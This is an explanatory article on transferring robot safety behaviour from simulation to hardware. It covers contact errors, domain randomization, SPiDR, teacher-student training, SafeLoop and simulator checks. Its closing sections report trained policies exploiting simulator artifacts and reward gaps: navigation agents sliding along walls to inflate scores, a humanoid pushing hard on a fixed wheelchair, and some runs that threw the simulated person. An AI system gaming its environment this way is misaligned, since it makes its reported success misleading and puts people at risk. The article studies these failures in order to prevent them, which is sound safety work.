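Contact causes much of the trouble because collisions are so short. Suppose a robot puts down a 300-gram glass at 0.5 metres per second, so the worktop absorbs 0.15 newton-seconds of momentum. If the real worktop stops the glass in 1 millisecond, the average force is 150 newtons. If the simulated worktop is too soft and takes 10 milliseconds, the average force is 15 newtons. The glass ends up in the same spot either way, but a glass that breaks at 50 newtons would break on the real worktop but not on the simulated one.

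In *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021) tossed a cube onto a table and tried to reproduce its path with Drake, MuJoCo and Bullet, three programs that compute motion and contact. The programs captured impacts with little bounce surprisingly well but generally failed to reproduce bouncing. Simulators have changed since then, but forces are still hard to match. *Proprioceptive Finger Force Estimation for Reliable Box Manipulation* (2026) compared a robot finger in MuJoCo with a real one that received the same commands. The forces typically differed by 5.3 newtons, though the test covered only one finger and one sequence of three taps.

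Some of the error comes from settings that nobody measured. *LABIT* (2026), a benchmark for industrial assembly, uses standard values for stiffness, damping and friction. Its simulated contacts happen at the right time and with roughly the right force, but their exact force and duration differ from those of real contacts. A part a millimetre out of place also touches with a different surface first, which changes the direction of the force.

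Simulated forces can also depend on the simulator's time-stepping method. *GS-Playground* (2026) simulated a gripper holding an object still, where the upward force from the fingers should equal the object's weight. The force swung widely with one of MuJoCo's time-stepping methods but stayed close to the weight with another. A team that computed damage from the swinging force could penalize a robot for a steady grip.

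All these errors carry over to simulated breakage, because a damage model such as DamageSim calculates damage from contact forces. Aljalbout and colleagues note that real friction varies with speed and that surfaces switch between sticking and slipping, while simulators mostly use simpler rules.

Errors in simulating a liquid can make a robot brake too hard. *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots* (2026) tested a method that predicts sloshing with a model much like a pendulum, whose rod length depends on the container and the liquid. The researchers deliberately gave the model wrong lengths and measured the results on a real robot. When the rod was 50% too long, the robot stopped in 0.92 seconds and the liquid tilted by up to 7.7 degrees, compared with 1.07 seconds and 3.9 degrees when the rod was 50% too short. The model may also underestimate sloshing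 when the liquid is shallow and the container is wide, as with soup in a bowl.

Errors in simulated heating change how much time the robot has to act. HomeLoop's pan of oil has a time constant of 250 seconds and ignites 170 seconds after the alarm. If a real pan is thinner and has a time constant of 200 seconds, the oil ignites after 136 seconds, assuming the same alarm temperature and an equally hot burner. A robot that has learned to finish another chore first could reach the pan too late.

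Simulators often let motors deliver any force instantly, but *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) lists voltage, current and heat among the limits on a real motor, along with a delay before it responds. *SONIC-K1* (2026) reports that a small humanoid robot's legs shook during steps and turns after its policy was trained in simulation with leg motors 1.9 to 2.8 times as strong as the manufacturer allows and with no delay. In simulation, the policy's success rate fell from 98.5% to 56.0% when the delay rose from 20 to 40 milliseconds.

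Delays can be much longer on cheap hardware. *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware* (2026) measured a delay of 76 milliseconds on a $300 four-legged robot, compared with under 5 milliseconds for the motors in typical research robots. With a 76-millisecond delay, an arm moving at 0.5 metres per second travels another 3.8 centimetres before it starts to brake.

Measuring a robot's motors can make its simulation much more accurate. *Around the World* (2026) fitted the motor model of a simulated 270-gram robot to recorded movements, which reduced the typical joint error from about 28 degrees with standard settings to less than 2 degrees. A few real collisions can also improve simulated contact. *CLASH* (2026) trained a network on many simulated collisions, corrected it with about ten real ones and plugged it into MuJoCo. Policies trained in the modified simulator succeeded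 twice as often at pushing objects in sequence on a real robot.

### Training across many versions of the physics

Domain randomization is the usual way to handle errors that remain after fitting. Each of 2,000 virtual kitchens might be assigned a random friction between 0.1 and 0.4, a random weight for the glass, and a random motor delay between 0 and 80 milliseconds. The policy isn't given these values, so it has to learn movements that work across all of them, perhaps gripping a little more firmly and braking a little earlier.

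According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), randomizing the simulator's physics helps when the real robot falls within or near the training range, but doesn't protect against arbitrary conditions. If the range is very wide, the policy may become slow and imprecise even on an ordinary robot, and *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) warns that some of the random combinations may be impossible to solve. It is therefore sensible to measure what can be measured, then randomize over the remaining uncertainty.

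A range in the wrong place can teach dangerous habits. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) describes three examples with a legged robot:

- If the simulated loads are too heavy, the robot learns to hold its body too high and tips over.
- If they are too light, it crouches, which raises the risk of its feet colliding and wears out its joints.
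- If the simulated ground has too much friction, it relies on grip that the real floor doesn't provide, and falls.

### Safe on average, dangerous in one kitchen

When a team combines domain randomization with a safety limit, the limit normally applies to the average over all the simulators:

maximise average reward over the simulators, subject to average cost over the simulators ≤ d

Suppose the kitchen robot trains on ten kinds of floor, with a limit of 5 points of average damage per crossing. It does no damage on nine of the floors and 40 points on the tenth, which is very slippery. The average is 4, so the policy meets the limit. But a robot works in one kitchen at a time, and a household with the tenth floor gets 40 points of damage per crossing for as long as it keeps the robot. Averaging over rollouts already allows occasional accidents, and averaging over simulators can allow all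 of them to happen in the same home.

The real world may also be more dangerous than every simulator. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can make domain randomization unsafe even when all the simulators are very close to reality. In a version of its example with round numbers, a robot chooses between two actions, and the more rewarding one leads to a costly state 51% of the time in every simulator. The safety limit is also 51%, so training selects that action and leaves no margin for error. In reality the action leads to the costly state 52% of the time, so the robot exceeds the limit even though the simulators are off by only one percentage point.

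Training over a wider range doesn't always create a safety margin. As and colleagues trained a simulated race car with a random throttle setting that varied from 0.4 to 0.6, then widened the range in steps until it ran from 0.1 to 0.9. The car broke the safety limit in the test simulator every time.

### SPiDR's bound on the real cost

SPiDR is a training method that builds the margin into the cost. It rests on this bound:

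real cost ≤ simulated cost + γL/(1−γ) × model mismatch

- Real cost is the expected total cost of the policy on the real robot. Simulated cost is the same total, averaged over the randomized simulators.
- γ is the discount factor that makes later steps count less.
- Model mismatch is the average distance between the next state that a simulator predicts and the one that follows in reality, over the states and actions that occur when the policy runs in simulation. Since outcomes can be random, As and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the simulated outcomes to turn them into the real ones.
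- L is the most that the expected future cost can change when the state changes by one unit.

With γ = 0.99, the factor γ/(1−γ) is 99. The factor is this large because an error at one step affects all later steps. If L is 1 and the mismatch is 0.001 at every step, the bound rises by 99 × 0.001, or about 0.1.

Whether 0.1 is realistic depends on L. Near the laptop, one centimetre can separate a clean delivery from a spill with a 1-point penalty, which makes L about 100 per metre. A mismatch of one millimetre per step then adds 9.9 to the bound, enough to use up most reasonable safety limits. The bound applies the steepest value of L everywhere, so the true increase may be much smaller, but it can't be calculated from the formula.

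The bound also requires the expected future cost to change gradually with the state. A yes/no cost doesn't, because it jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the robot crosses a line. One of the two hardware tests by As and colleagues uses a yes/no cost, so strictly speaking the guarantee doesn't cover it.

### Disagreement as a stand-in for the mismatch

A team can't compute the bound before deployment, because measuring the mismatch takes data from the real robot. SPiDR estimates it from how much the randomized simulators disagree with one another:

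1. Many copies of the robot train in parallel, each in a simulator with its own random physics.
2. At every step, a group of other simulators with different physics also computes what would happen next from the same state and action.
3. The program takes the variance of each part of the predicted state, such as a joint angle or a speed, and adds these variances up.
4. It multiplies the sum by a weight λ and adds the result to the ordinary cost.
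5. A standard constrained training algorithm then uses this larger cost in place of the ordinary one.

Suppose four simulators each predict that a glass will move 3 millimetres in the next step. The variance is 0, so the robot receives no extra penalty. On a wet patch they predict 1, 3, 3 and 5 millimetres. The variance is 2, so with λ = 0.1 the extra penalty is 0.2, even though nothing has spilled. The robot therefore learns to prefer dry routes, or to move slowly where the outcome is uncertain.

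As and colleagues found that groups of eight or more simulators kept the policy safe in the three simulated tasks they checked, and that groups of up to 32 added little to the training time.

The guarantee assumes that reality is close to the simulated family. As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the real mismatch is at most a multiple of the disagreement among the simulators, plus a term that grows with the distance between reality and the randomized simulators, plus terms that shrink as the number of simulators grows. Adding simulators does not reduce the distance term. If none of the simulated kitchens has a wet floor, all the simulators predict that the glass will be fine, so the penalty is zero and the robot crosses the puddle at full speed. The method also penalizes harmless disagreement as well as dangerous disagreement. If the simulators differ about how a tea towel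 will crumple, and the towel is part of the state, the robot is penalized for that too.

### Tests on a walking robot and a race car

As and colleagues first tested SPiDR in six simulated tasks where the test physics differed from the training physics. Some tasks changed a property that had stayed fixed in training, such as the length of a pole or the friction of the floor. In the race-car task, the training simulators left out the forces between the tyres and the ground, which the test simulator included. SPiDR stayed within the cost limit in all six tasks, while ordinary domain randomization exceeded it in all six. The race-car result is the most reassuring, because none of the training simulators had modelled the tyre forces.

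The first hardware platform was the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot that had to follow commands to walk and turn. It received one penalty point for each time step in which any joint entered the outer 25% of its range, where the legs can hit each other. Each policy ran ten trials. Domain randomization met the penalty limit in simulation but far exceeded it on the real robot. SPiDR stayed within the limit, and did so again with a different underlying learning algorithm. It also completed every trial without falling. RAMU, a competing method from robust reinforcement learning, followed the commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest. The researchers ran RAMU with its default settings and without domain randomization, which probably explains much of its poor performance.

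The second platform was a fast remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal past three obstacles. The penalty for hitting an obstacle increased with speed, and leaving the arena was also penalized. In five trials, domain randomization again exceeded the limit and SPiDR stayed within it. Lowering the limit during training to 7.5, or even to 0, did not keep the real car within the true limit. At 0, the training algorithm couldn't find a policy that met the constraint even in simulation.

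SPiDR lost little performance in these tests. On the Go1, its reward dropped about as much from simulation to reality as domain randomization's did. The car did better with SPiDR because it drove more slowly and no longer overshot the goal. In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, a weight of 0.6 kept the policy within the limit at every level of error tested but reduced its reward somewhat. A robot that avoids uncertain situations will also avoid some that are safe.

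The researchers chose the final value of λ by testing on the real robots. They started with a value that made the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost, then lowered it until the real cost came close to the limit. For the car they tried 45, 55, 60 and 65, and at 45 the car stayed safe and still reached the goal. The first real run is therefore safe only if the starting guess is high enough, and that guess depends on how well the engineers know their simulator's faults.

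These tests are good evidence that a safety limit can carry over to hardware, but the dangers were simple. The Go1's safety limit protected its own legs. The car's obstacles never moved, and a motion-capture system gave the car its exact position. A kitchen robot has to recognise a laptop from camera images, and no one knows how well SPiDR's margin would hold in that setting.

### Worst cases, better simulators and tests before deployment

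Robust optimisation requires the policy to meet the limit in the worst of the simulators. In the example with ten floors, a policy that does 40 points of damage on the tenth floor would fail. The robot would have to learn a gait that meets the limit on that floor, even if it walks more slowly on the other nine. This addresses the problem of averages more directly, and some versions have mathematical guarantees.

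It is harder to carry out, though. One reason, As and colleagues explain, is that the worst simulator for the reward may not be the worst one for the cost. A slippery floor may cause the most spills while a sticky one slows the robot most, so training has to deal with two worst cases at once. Teams also usually have to rebuild much of their training software. SPiDR is less precise about which situations are dangerous, but it fits into ordinary domain randomization. The set of simulators used limits how well either approach can work.

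Planning for the worst case can also make a robot perform worse. *On Surprising Effects of Risk-Aware Domain Randomization for Contact-Rich Sampling-based Predictive Control* (2026) simulated a robot pushing a T-shaped block into place. The robot chose its movements by trying them out in several randomized simulators. Judging each movement by its worst result generally gave the poorest performance, which declined further as simulators were added. Judging by the best result worked best, apparently because it made good solutions easier to find. The experiment had no safety limit, so it doesn't show whether planning for the worst case prevents accidents.

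Another option is to train mostly in a fast simulator and finish in a more accurate one. As and colleagues cite 2023 work by Hsu and colleagues, who added such a step before deployment. An accurate simulator can contain a danger that all the fast ones leave out, such as the wet floor, which comparing the fast ones would not reveal. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which eight of ten policies trained with the best-matching physics model managed a real grasp, and none of those trained with the worst model did. But an accurate simulator takes more computing time, and somebody first has to build it and know which physics it needs. For a kitchen robot it probably makes sense to use the accurate simulator only for the most dangerous moments, such as pouring near the laptop, and SPiDR's penalty for the rest.

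Tangri and Calliess (2026) point out in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* that SPiDR's guarantee applies to the training procedure, not to the particular policy it produces. Their method, Dejavu, tests each new policy before it controls the robot. It does this by recording what an older policy, already known to be safe, does in the real environment. It weights each recorded cost by how much more or less likely the new policy would have been to take the same actions, which is importance sampling applied to actions instead of scenes. The new policy takes over only when a cautious upper estimate of its average cost falls below the limit. In the experiments, the chance that any policy in the series would exceed the limit was at most 10%, however poor the simulator.

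Tangri and Calliess compared the two methods on three simulated benchmarks, with 20 training runs each. Both stayed safe, but SPiDR earned less reward and needed a penalty tuned for each environment. Unlike SPiDR, however, Dejavu used data from the test environment. On the two benchmarks with simulated robots, it was allowed up to 10 million steps there, which would take a real robot about 56 hours at 50 steps a second.

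Dejavu also assumes that the environment stays the same and that the old policy sometimes does what the new one would do. If the old kitchen robot never carried a glass past the left side of the laptop, its records contain nothing about how often a robot would spill there.

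## Training with information the real robot will not have

Training software has access to the full state of a simulated world, including the temperature of every hob and the position of a child behind a door, while a real robot has only its sensor readings. The part of this state that the robot can't observe is called privileged information, and engineers use it in two standard ways to speed up training. They can train a teacher policy that receives this information, then train a student policy to copy the teacher from sensor readings alone. Or they can give the information to a critic, a network that scores the policy's behaviour during training, and remove the critic before the robot starts work.

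Both methods have produced capable robots. But a student that copies its teacher can lose the teacher's caution, because it learns the movements without the information that made them safe.

### Teachers with a full view

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Learning by cheating*, demonstrated the teacher method with simulated cars:

1. The teacher received an exact map of the surrounding lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians. It learned to drive by imitating about four hours of driving by a hand-written autopilot.
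2. The student received the picture from one forward-facing camera, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left". It learned to aim for the same points on the road as the teacher.
3. The student then drove, and the teacher supplied the right answer for every situation the student got into, including those that followed from its own mistakes. Researchers call this step DAgger.

The method separates learning to act from learning to see. The student was the first system to complete every task in the original CARLA driving benchmark. In most conditions, it also committed infractions at most a tenth as often as a leading earlier system.

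*Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020) applied the idea to four-legged robots. *Reinforcement Learning For Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2024) explains that the teacher receives the contacts and forces at the feet and the shape of the ground, and compresses them into a short code. The student estimates that code from recent readings of its own body sensors. *PA-LOCO* (2024) describes a related method, RMA, that adapts to new conditions within fractions of a second. It also describes a method that gives the teacher simulated motor failures so that the student learns to identify faults.

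This method suits walking because the hidden facts have effects that the robot can sense. If a foot sinks further than expected, the ground is probably soft. An ordinary camera image, however, does not show whether a hob is hot.

### Critics that stay behind in the simulator

In an actor-critic algorithm, the actor is the policy and the critic predicts how much reward will follow from the current situation. After each step, the training program compares the outcome with the prediction:

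surprise = reward + γ × (predicted value of the next situation) − (predicted value of this one)

When an action turns out better than the critic predicted, training makes that action more likely. The robot doesn't need the critic to act, so the critic can use any information the simulator has. *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017) gave the critic the full state of the scene and the actor only camera images. This improved learning and allowed more complex handling skills to transfer to real robots. Some projects now give extra information to both a teacher and a critic. In *Teacher Motion Priors* (2025), a legged robot's teacher receives privileged information and trains with a critic that receives noise-free measurements.

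An actor trained this way never receives the hidden facts, so it doesn't lose them when it moves to the real robot. The critic can still discourage a cautious habit. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) points out that a critic that receives only the current state can't account for whether the robot has already gathered the information it needs.

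Suppose the kitchen robot turns its camera to the hob's control knob and back, and loses 0.1 points for the time taken. A critic that sees only the state still predicts a value of 5, because the kitchen hasn't changed. The surprise is −0.1 (with γ close to 1), so training discourages the look. If the critic also receives the robot's history, its prediction might rise to 5.5, because a robot that has read the knob can choose the right path. The surprise is then +0.4. Baisero and Amato proposed a critic that uses both state and history, and proved that it doesn't bias the training. In tests that required remembering information, training with this critic produced better policies, was faster, or both.

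### How averaging removes the danger

An invented example shows how a student can lose its teacher's caution. A hob is hot half the time and looks the same either way. The teacher knows the temperature and keeps the robot's arm 50 centimetres away when the hob is hot and 10 centimetres away when it is cold. The student has only a camera, so it has to choose one distance d for both cases. If training minimises the squared difference from the teacher, the error is

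error(d) = 0.5 × (d − 50)² + 0.5 × (d − 10)²

The student's mean squared error is smallest, at 400, when it keeps the arm 30 centimetres from the hob. If the arm has to stay at least 40 centimetres from a hot hob, the student is too close whenever the hob is hot, which is half the time. Always keeping 40 centimetres away would be safe, but it would raise the error to 500, so training moves the student back towards 30 centimetres.

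The rarer the danger, the closer the student gets. The result also depends on how training measures error. Minimising the absolute difference, as Chen and colleagues did for their car's path, makes the student follow the more common case.

| Share of time the hob is hot | Student's distance, squared error | Student's distance, absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14 cm | 10 cm |
| 50% | 30 cm | Anywhere from 10 to 50 cm |
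| 75% | 40 cm | 50 cm |
| 90% | 46 cm | 50 cm |

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) proved a general version for policies that output probabilities in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*. The student that imitates best gives each action the average probability the teacher gives it across all the states that look the same to the student. With the hob, such a student would choose 50 or 10 centimetres at random, each half the time, so in a quarter of its approaches it would be 10 centimetres from a hot hob.

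In one of their test tasks, an agent faces several doors. One opens with a code that the agent can find by trial and error, and opening it earns 1 point. Of the other doors, one earns 2 points and the rest lose the agent 2 points each. The teacher knows which door earns 2 points and opens it immediately. The student cannot tell these other doors apart, so it learns to open one of them at random. With four doors in total, it loses two-thirds of a point on average, although the door with the code would have earned it 1 point. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) calls such a teacher "inimitable".

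### The teacher that never checks the knob

The robot could solve the hob problem by looking at the control knob. But the teacher already knows the temperature, so it never looks, and the student has no example of looking to copy. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the known failures of copying a privileged teacher, a method that can't encourage actions whose only purpose is to gather information.

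*RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) measured the effect in a small simulated maze, where an agent has to cross a grid without hitting an obstacle. The teacher sees all the squares around it and can move in any direction without turning. The student sees only the three squares in front of it, so it has to turn to check where it is going.

The teacher succeeded every time, but a student that copied its recorded moves succeeded in 12% of runs. DAgger raised this only to 15%, because the teacher never recommends a turn, wherever the student ends up. A student that learned by trial and error, without a teacher, succeeded every time. When Mammadov and colleagues gave the students the same observations as the teacher, every copying method matched or nearly matched the teacher, which is good evidence that the missing information caused the failures.

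A team that tests only the teacher would miss this problem. In the kitchen, the teacher could pass a thousand hot hobs without an accident, and the student could score well on every ordinary measure of imitation and still burn things.

### Limiting the teacher to what the student can know

An obvious remedy is to hide the same facts from the teacher but keep penalizing it for the harm. A teacher that is penalized for every burn but doesn't know the hob's temperature has to keep its distance all the time or learn to read the knob. The student can copy either habit.

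*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) did this for simulated driving, with a hand-written expert as the teacher. The expert was changed to ignore pedestrians and vehicles outside the student's camera view, taking account of weather and time of day. Its safety margins were also widened, because the original expert knew every vehicle's exact speed and could safely leave very small gaps. Such gaps are dangerous for a student that has to estimate speed from images. The new expert brakes for visible hazards nearby, drives more slowly in heavy rain and at night, and leaves more room when it turns across oncoming traffic.

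They then trained the same student on equal amounts of data from each expert. Its driving score, which combines progress with a penalty for infractions, rose from 22.5 to 34.1 out of 100 on long routes, but only from 83.6 to 84.9 on short ones. The expert's score on the long routes stayed at 73, so the student improved because the new expert was easier to learn from, not because it drove better. The combined score doesn't show how much of the gain came from fewer accidents. Nguyen and colleagues note that they had to tune the restrictions by hand for driving. A kitchen robot would need its own list of what it can and can't see.

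RAIL learns what information to hide from the teacher's policy. One network turns the teacher's observations into a code, and another does the same for the student's. Training makes the two codes for the same moment similar and the codes for different moments dissimilar, so the codes tend to keep only what both teacher and student can observe. The teacher's policy acts on its code alone, and the student later uses the same policy with its own code.

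The student then succeeded in every run of the maze, up from 12% with plain copying. This worked only because the reward couldn't change the networks that produce the code. When Mammadov and colleagues let the reward change those networks, the student's success rate fell to 18%.

They also checked for leaks in another task, where only the teacher was given the goal, which was one of four corners. A separate network predicted the goal from the teacher's code correctly 25.4% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. A safety team could use the same check to see whether the hob's temperature has leaked into its teacher's code. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) tested a similar idea in two environments.

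*Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024) takes a softer approach, penalizing the teacher for acting in ways the student can't predict. When Mammadov and colleagues ran this method in their maze, the student reached 74% and the teacher fell to 95%. Choosing the size of the penalty is hard because a small one leaves the teacher's habits unchanged and a large one makes the teacher worse at the task. All of this evidence comes from simulation, and none of the tasks had a hazard like the hob, which looks harmless when it is dangerous.

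### Letting the student learn from its own mistakes

A student can also train by trial and error in the simulator, where it can learn to look at the knob because doing so raises its reward, rather than by copying. Suppose burns carry a large penalty, and the robot loses 1 point for the extra time it takes to stay 50 centimetres away instead of 10, and 0.2 points for checking the knob. A robot that always keeps its distance loses 1 point per trip. If the hob is hot half the time, a robot that checks first loses an average of 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7 points, so training favours checking. If the hob is hot 90% of the time, a robot that checks first loses an average of 0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1 points, so training favours staying away without looking.

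But learning from camera images by trial and error is slow, and the robot has to discover the useful look by chance. In one of Mammadov and colleagues' harder tasks, trial and error alone reached 78%, compared with 98% for RAIL. Engineers therefore often have the student copy a teacher first, then continue by trial and error. Weihs and colleagues warn that this can be worse than starting from scratch, because the student first has to unlearn what it copied.

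Their own method, ADVISOR, decides in each situation how much to trust the teacher. A helper network tries to predict the teacher's action from the student's observations, and the gap between its prediction and the teacher's choice sets a weight:

weight = e^(−α × gap)

training loss = weight × imitation loss + (1 − weight) × trial-and-error loss

At the hob, the teacher is certain about the right distance but the helper can only guess 50/50. The gap between them is 0.69 by Weihs and colleagues' measure. With α = 4, the weight on imitation is 0.06, so the student learns almost entirely from its own rewards and penalties. On the way to the table, the helper predicts the teacher well, so the weight is close to 1 and the student copies the teacher.

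In two harder versions of a task where the agent crosses rivers of lava on a grid, ADVISOR scored 0.77 and 0.80 out of 1, while no other type of method scored above 0.04. The gains were smaller in realistic simulated homes. ADVISOR reached a given point in 88.2% of runs, compared with 79.0% for trial and error alone, but found a named object slightly less often (29.9% compared with 31.6%).

Whether copying or trial and error works better also depends on how predictable the robot's movements are. Song and colleagues compared them on simulated walking bodies. Without random disturbances, the copying method DAgger performed best on all three bodies and needed less computing time. As they added random noise to the motors, trial and error began to perform better.

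They also found that the best teacher for a noisy robot was trained with even more noise than the robot would have. The improvement was substantial for a humanoid and modest for a dog-like robot. A teacher with unreliable movements probably has to act in ways that are safe across many similar situations, which also suits a student that can't tell those situations apart.

### Memory and extra sensors

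Some facts that are now hidden were visible earlier. If the robot saw a resident turn on the hob two minutes ago, it can infer that the hob is hot, provided its policy has memory. *LEASH* (2026) includes a "Sequential Memory" category in its safety tests for robot arms, with 15 simulated tasks and 2 physical ones. The category's sample task involves a pan that is being heated.

Many policies remember very little. Song and colleagues tried giving the student two, three or four recent frames on a noisy humanoid. The extra frames sometimes helped training by trial and error but did not help the student that learned by copying. Four frames cover only a fraction of a second. At 20 steps a second, remembering the resident at the hob two minutes earlier would take a history of 2,400 steps or a separate record that the hob is on. Memory also can't help if the robot was in another room when somebody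 turned the knob.

Adding a sensor can let a robot observe something that would otherwise be hidden from it. Nguyen and colleagues added lidar, which measures distance with laser light, to a simulated car with cameras all around. The car's score on the long routes rose from 43 to 52, and adding radar raised it to 54. With a thermal camera, the kitchen student could tell a hot hob from a cold one and copy the teacher's distances of 50 and 10 centimetres. HAZARD's simulated agents already receive a blurred temperature map.

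None of these projects tested a thermal camera on a student policy, though. A simulated thermal camera would need to reproduce realistic errors, since shiny metal gives off little heat radiation and can look much cooler than it is. The robot also has to point the camera at the hob, which it won't learn from a teacher that never looks around.

### SafeLoop

*SafeLoop* is the clearest case so far of privileged training that reduced hazards on a physical robot. It leaves the robot's VLA unchanged and adds two modules. A risk predictor estimates whether something is about to go wrong, and a decider chooses to continue, save the current arm position as a safe point, or back up to an earlier one. After backing up, the VLA tries again and may take a different path, because it picks its movements partly at random.

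Most of the training labels come from the simulator's contacts, object positions and movements. *SafeLoop* covers hazards to the robot's body, such as a collision or a stuck arm, and hazards to objects, such as a cup that falls or topples. The predictor uses the last three camera frames, the arm's joint readings, the instruction and the VLA's proposed movement. For each kind of hazard, it outputs the probability that one will happen soon and an estimate of how soon. For example, a probability of 0.8 and a time estimate of 0.2 for the body, with 0.05 and 1.0 for objects, mean that the arm will probably hit something very soon but the objects are fairly safe.

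The decider acts about once a second, and its actor has 49 inputs. For each of three recent moments, the actor receives nine joint and gripper values, the four forecasts, and two estimates of whether a hazard is already happening. The other four inputs track the decider's saved positions and progress. During training, the critic receives 56 inputs: the same 49 plus seven exact hazard and outcome signals from the simulator. The decider gets no images, so its information about what the cameras see comes mainly from the four forecasts and the two estimates.

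The decider begins by imitating a simple rule of backing up when the forecast risk is high. The rule uses the forecasts and not the simulator's hidden facts, so the decider can copy it without the averaging problem. The weight on this imitation falls to zero during the first 80% of training. After that, the decider learns from a reward for finishing the task, a penalty for hazards and a small penalty for unnecessary interventions.

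In simulation, the researchers ran 24 tasks 16 times each. With π0 as the VLA, collisions and other body hazards fell from 20.8% of rollouts to 5.2%, and object hazards fell from 30.2% to 6.8%. Task success barely changed, from 59.4% to 59.6%. With one camera frame instead of three, the hazard rates rose to 16.1% and 19.8%, so even a short memory helped substantially. The simple rule alone lowered the rates to 7.3% and 8.9%, so most of the improvement came from the forecasts and the option to back up, with a smaller gain from learning. The researchers didn't test a critic without the seven extra signals, so it is unknown how much the privileged information contributed.

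They then moved the decider unchanged to a pair of real arms, which folded cloth, stacked cups and put a toy in a drawer. Over 75 rollouts, hazards fell by 78%, and the arms finished their tasks about as often as before. The risk predictor needed tuning on labelled real images, so the trial shows that a decision rule learned in simulation can transfer if real data teaches the robot to see the danger. Corrections from people supervising a working robot could supply more such labels.

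The trial was small, and a collision or a falling cup is often visible on camera before it happens. A hob that looks the same hot and cold would be a harder test. If such hobs were hot half the time in training, a predictor could at best forecast a 50% chance of a burn, but that average is more useful than the student's 30 centimetres. If a burn loses the robot 100 points and a detour loses it 1, a decider should keep away whenever the risk is above 1%. But the forecast depends on how often the hob was hot in training. If it was hot one time in 200, the forecast would be 0.5%, and the robot would reach straight past the hob.

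## Checking for shortcuts and simulator artifacts

A policy can pass every test in its own simulator for the wrong reason. It may have learned a shortcut, a cue that predicts danger in the training scenes but not in the real world. If every dangerous kitchen in training contains the same red-handled knife, the robot may learn to avoid red handles. Or the policy may rely on a simulator artifact, a behaviour of the simulator with no counterpart in reality. If simulated glasses stick to the worktop too firmly, the robot may learn to brush past them.

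Shortcuts and simulator artifacts need different tests. A robot that avoids red handles will fail in the same simulator when given a black-handled knife. A robot that relies on glasses being unrealistically sticky will pass in every simulated kitchen, because they all have the same wrong physics. New training scenes can remove a shortcut, but fixing an artifact usually requires changing the simulator.

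### The wheelchair that couldn't tip over

In *Into My Arms*, Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot by trial and error in simulation to lift a person out of bed and into a wheelchair. The researchers had fixed the simulated wheelchair in place, so some policies learned to get the person into the seat by pushing hard against it. The same force would have tipped over a real wheelchair.

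A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how little force that takes. Suppose an empty chair weighs 15 kilograms, its brakes are on, and its centre of mass is 25 centimetres from the wheels it would tip over. If the robot pushes on an armrest 65 centimetres above the floor, the chair starts to tip at

push = weight × distance to the wheels / height = 15 × 9.81 × 0.25 / 0.65 ≈ 57 newtons

This is about the weight of a 6-kilogram bag, and the robot was carrying a 15-kilogram mannequin.

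To fix the problem, Miller and colleagues enlarged the chair's collision mesh, the shape that the simulator uses to compute contact. Policies trained with the bulkier chair kept their arms clear of it, and the robot no longer touched the real one. The researchers didn't measure whether this reduced success or accuracy. It probably made the placement harder, because the chair was a compact Japanese model with a 40-centimetre seat, which already left little room. The larger mesh also prevents useful contact, such as steadying the chair with a forearm. And the policy still hasn't learned that furniture can tip, so the same problem could occur with any other object that the simulator holds in place. A simulated chair that can roll and tip, with a penalty for tipping it, would allow gentle contact, but it would require measuring the real chair's mass and brakes.

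The real robot's motor controller also behaved differently from the simulated one, and the difference grew with speed, so the researchers ran the movements at a third of the training speed.

The robot then moved the mannequin from bed to wheelchair without help, with the chair in two positions. Miller and colleagues believe this is a first for a humanoid. But the robot was replaying movements recorded in the simulator without reacting to what happened, and the same recording sometimes failed. They report no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the corrected movement is physically possible, but not how often it works.

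Some dangerous behaviour in simulation comes from the reward rather than from a shortcut or a simulator artifact. When the researchers trained the robot on a longer transfer without their extra guidance, two of five training runs produced a policy that threw the simulated person through the air. Those runs needed a better safety signal, because their reward didn't discourage throwing and more accurate physics wouldn't necessarily have prevented it.

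### Agents that slid along walls

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known simulator exploit in indoor navigation. In Habitat, the simulator that later became Habitat 3.0, an agent that hit a wall slid along it, whereas a real robot with a bump sensor stops when it touches the wall. Trained agents used the sliding to cut corners. This improved their main score, which rewarded short routes, because Habitat measured each step as a straight line, even if the line passed through a wall.

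Kadian and colleagues scanned a laboratory room and sent nine navigation policies along the same routes in the real room and in its copy, 810 runs in all. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. They then searched for the simulator settings that best predicted the real results, and the correlation rose to 0.844 with sliding switched off.

Training with sliding inflated simulator scores more than it hurt performance on the real robot. One policy that used only a colour camera and had trained with sliding scored 0.80 out of 1 in the original simulator, 0.64 in the simulator with sliding off, and 0.61 on the real robot. The two colour-camera policies trained without sliding scored 0.33 and 0.44 on the real robot, but they had also trained with motor noise, so the difference may not be due to sliding alone. These tests used a small room with cardboard boxes as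 obstacles. In larger scanned buildings, the score of a depth-camera policy trained with sliding fell from 0.66 to 0.35 when the researchers switched sliding off.

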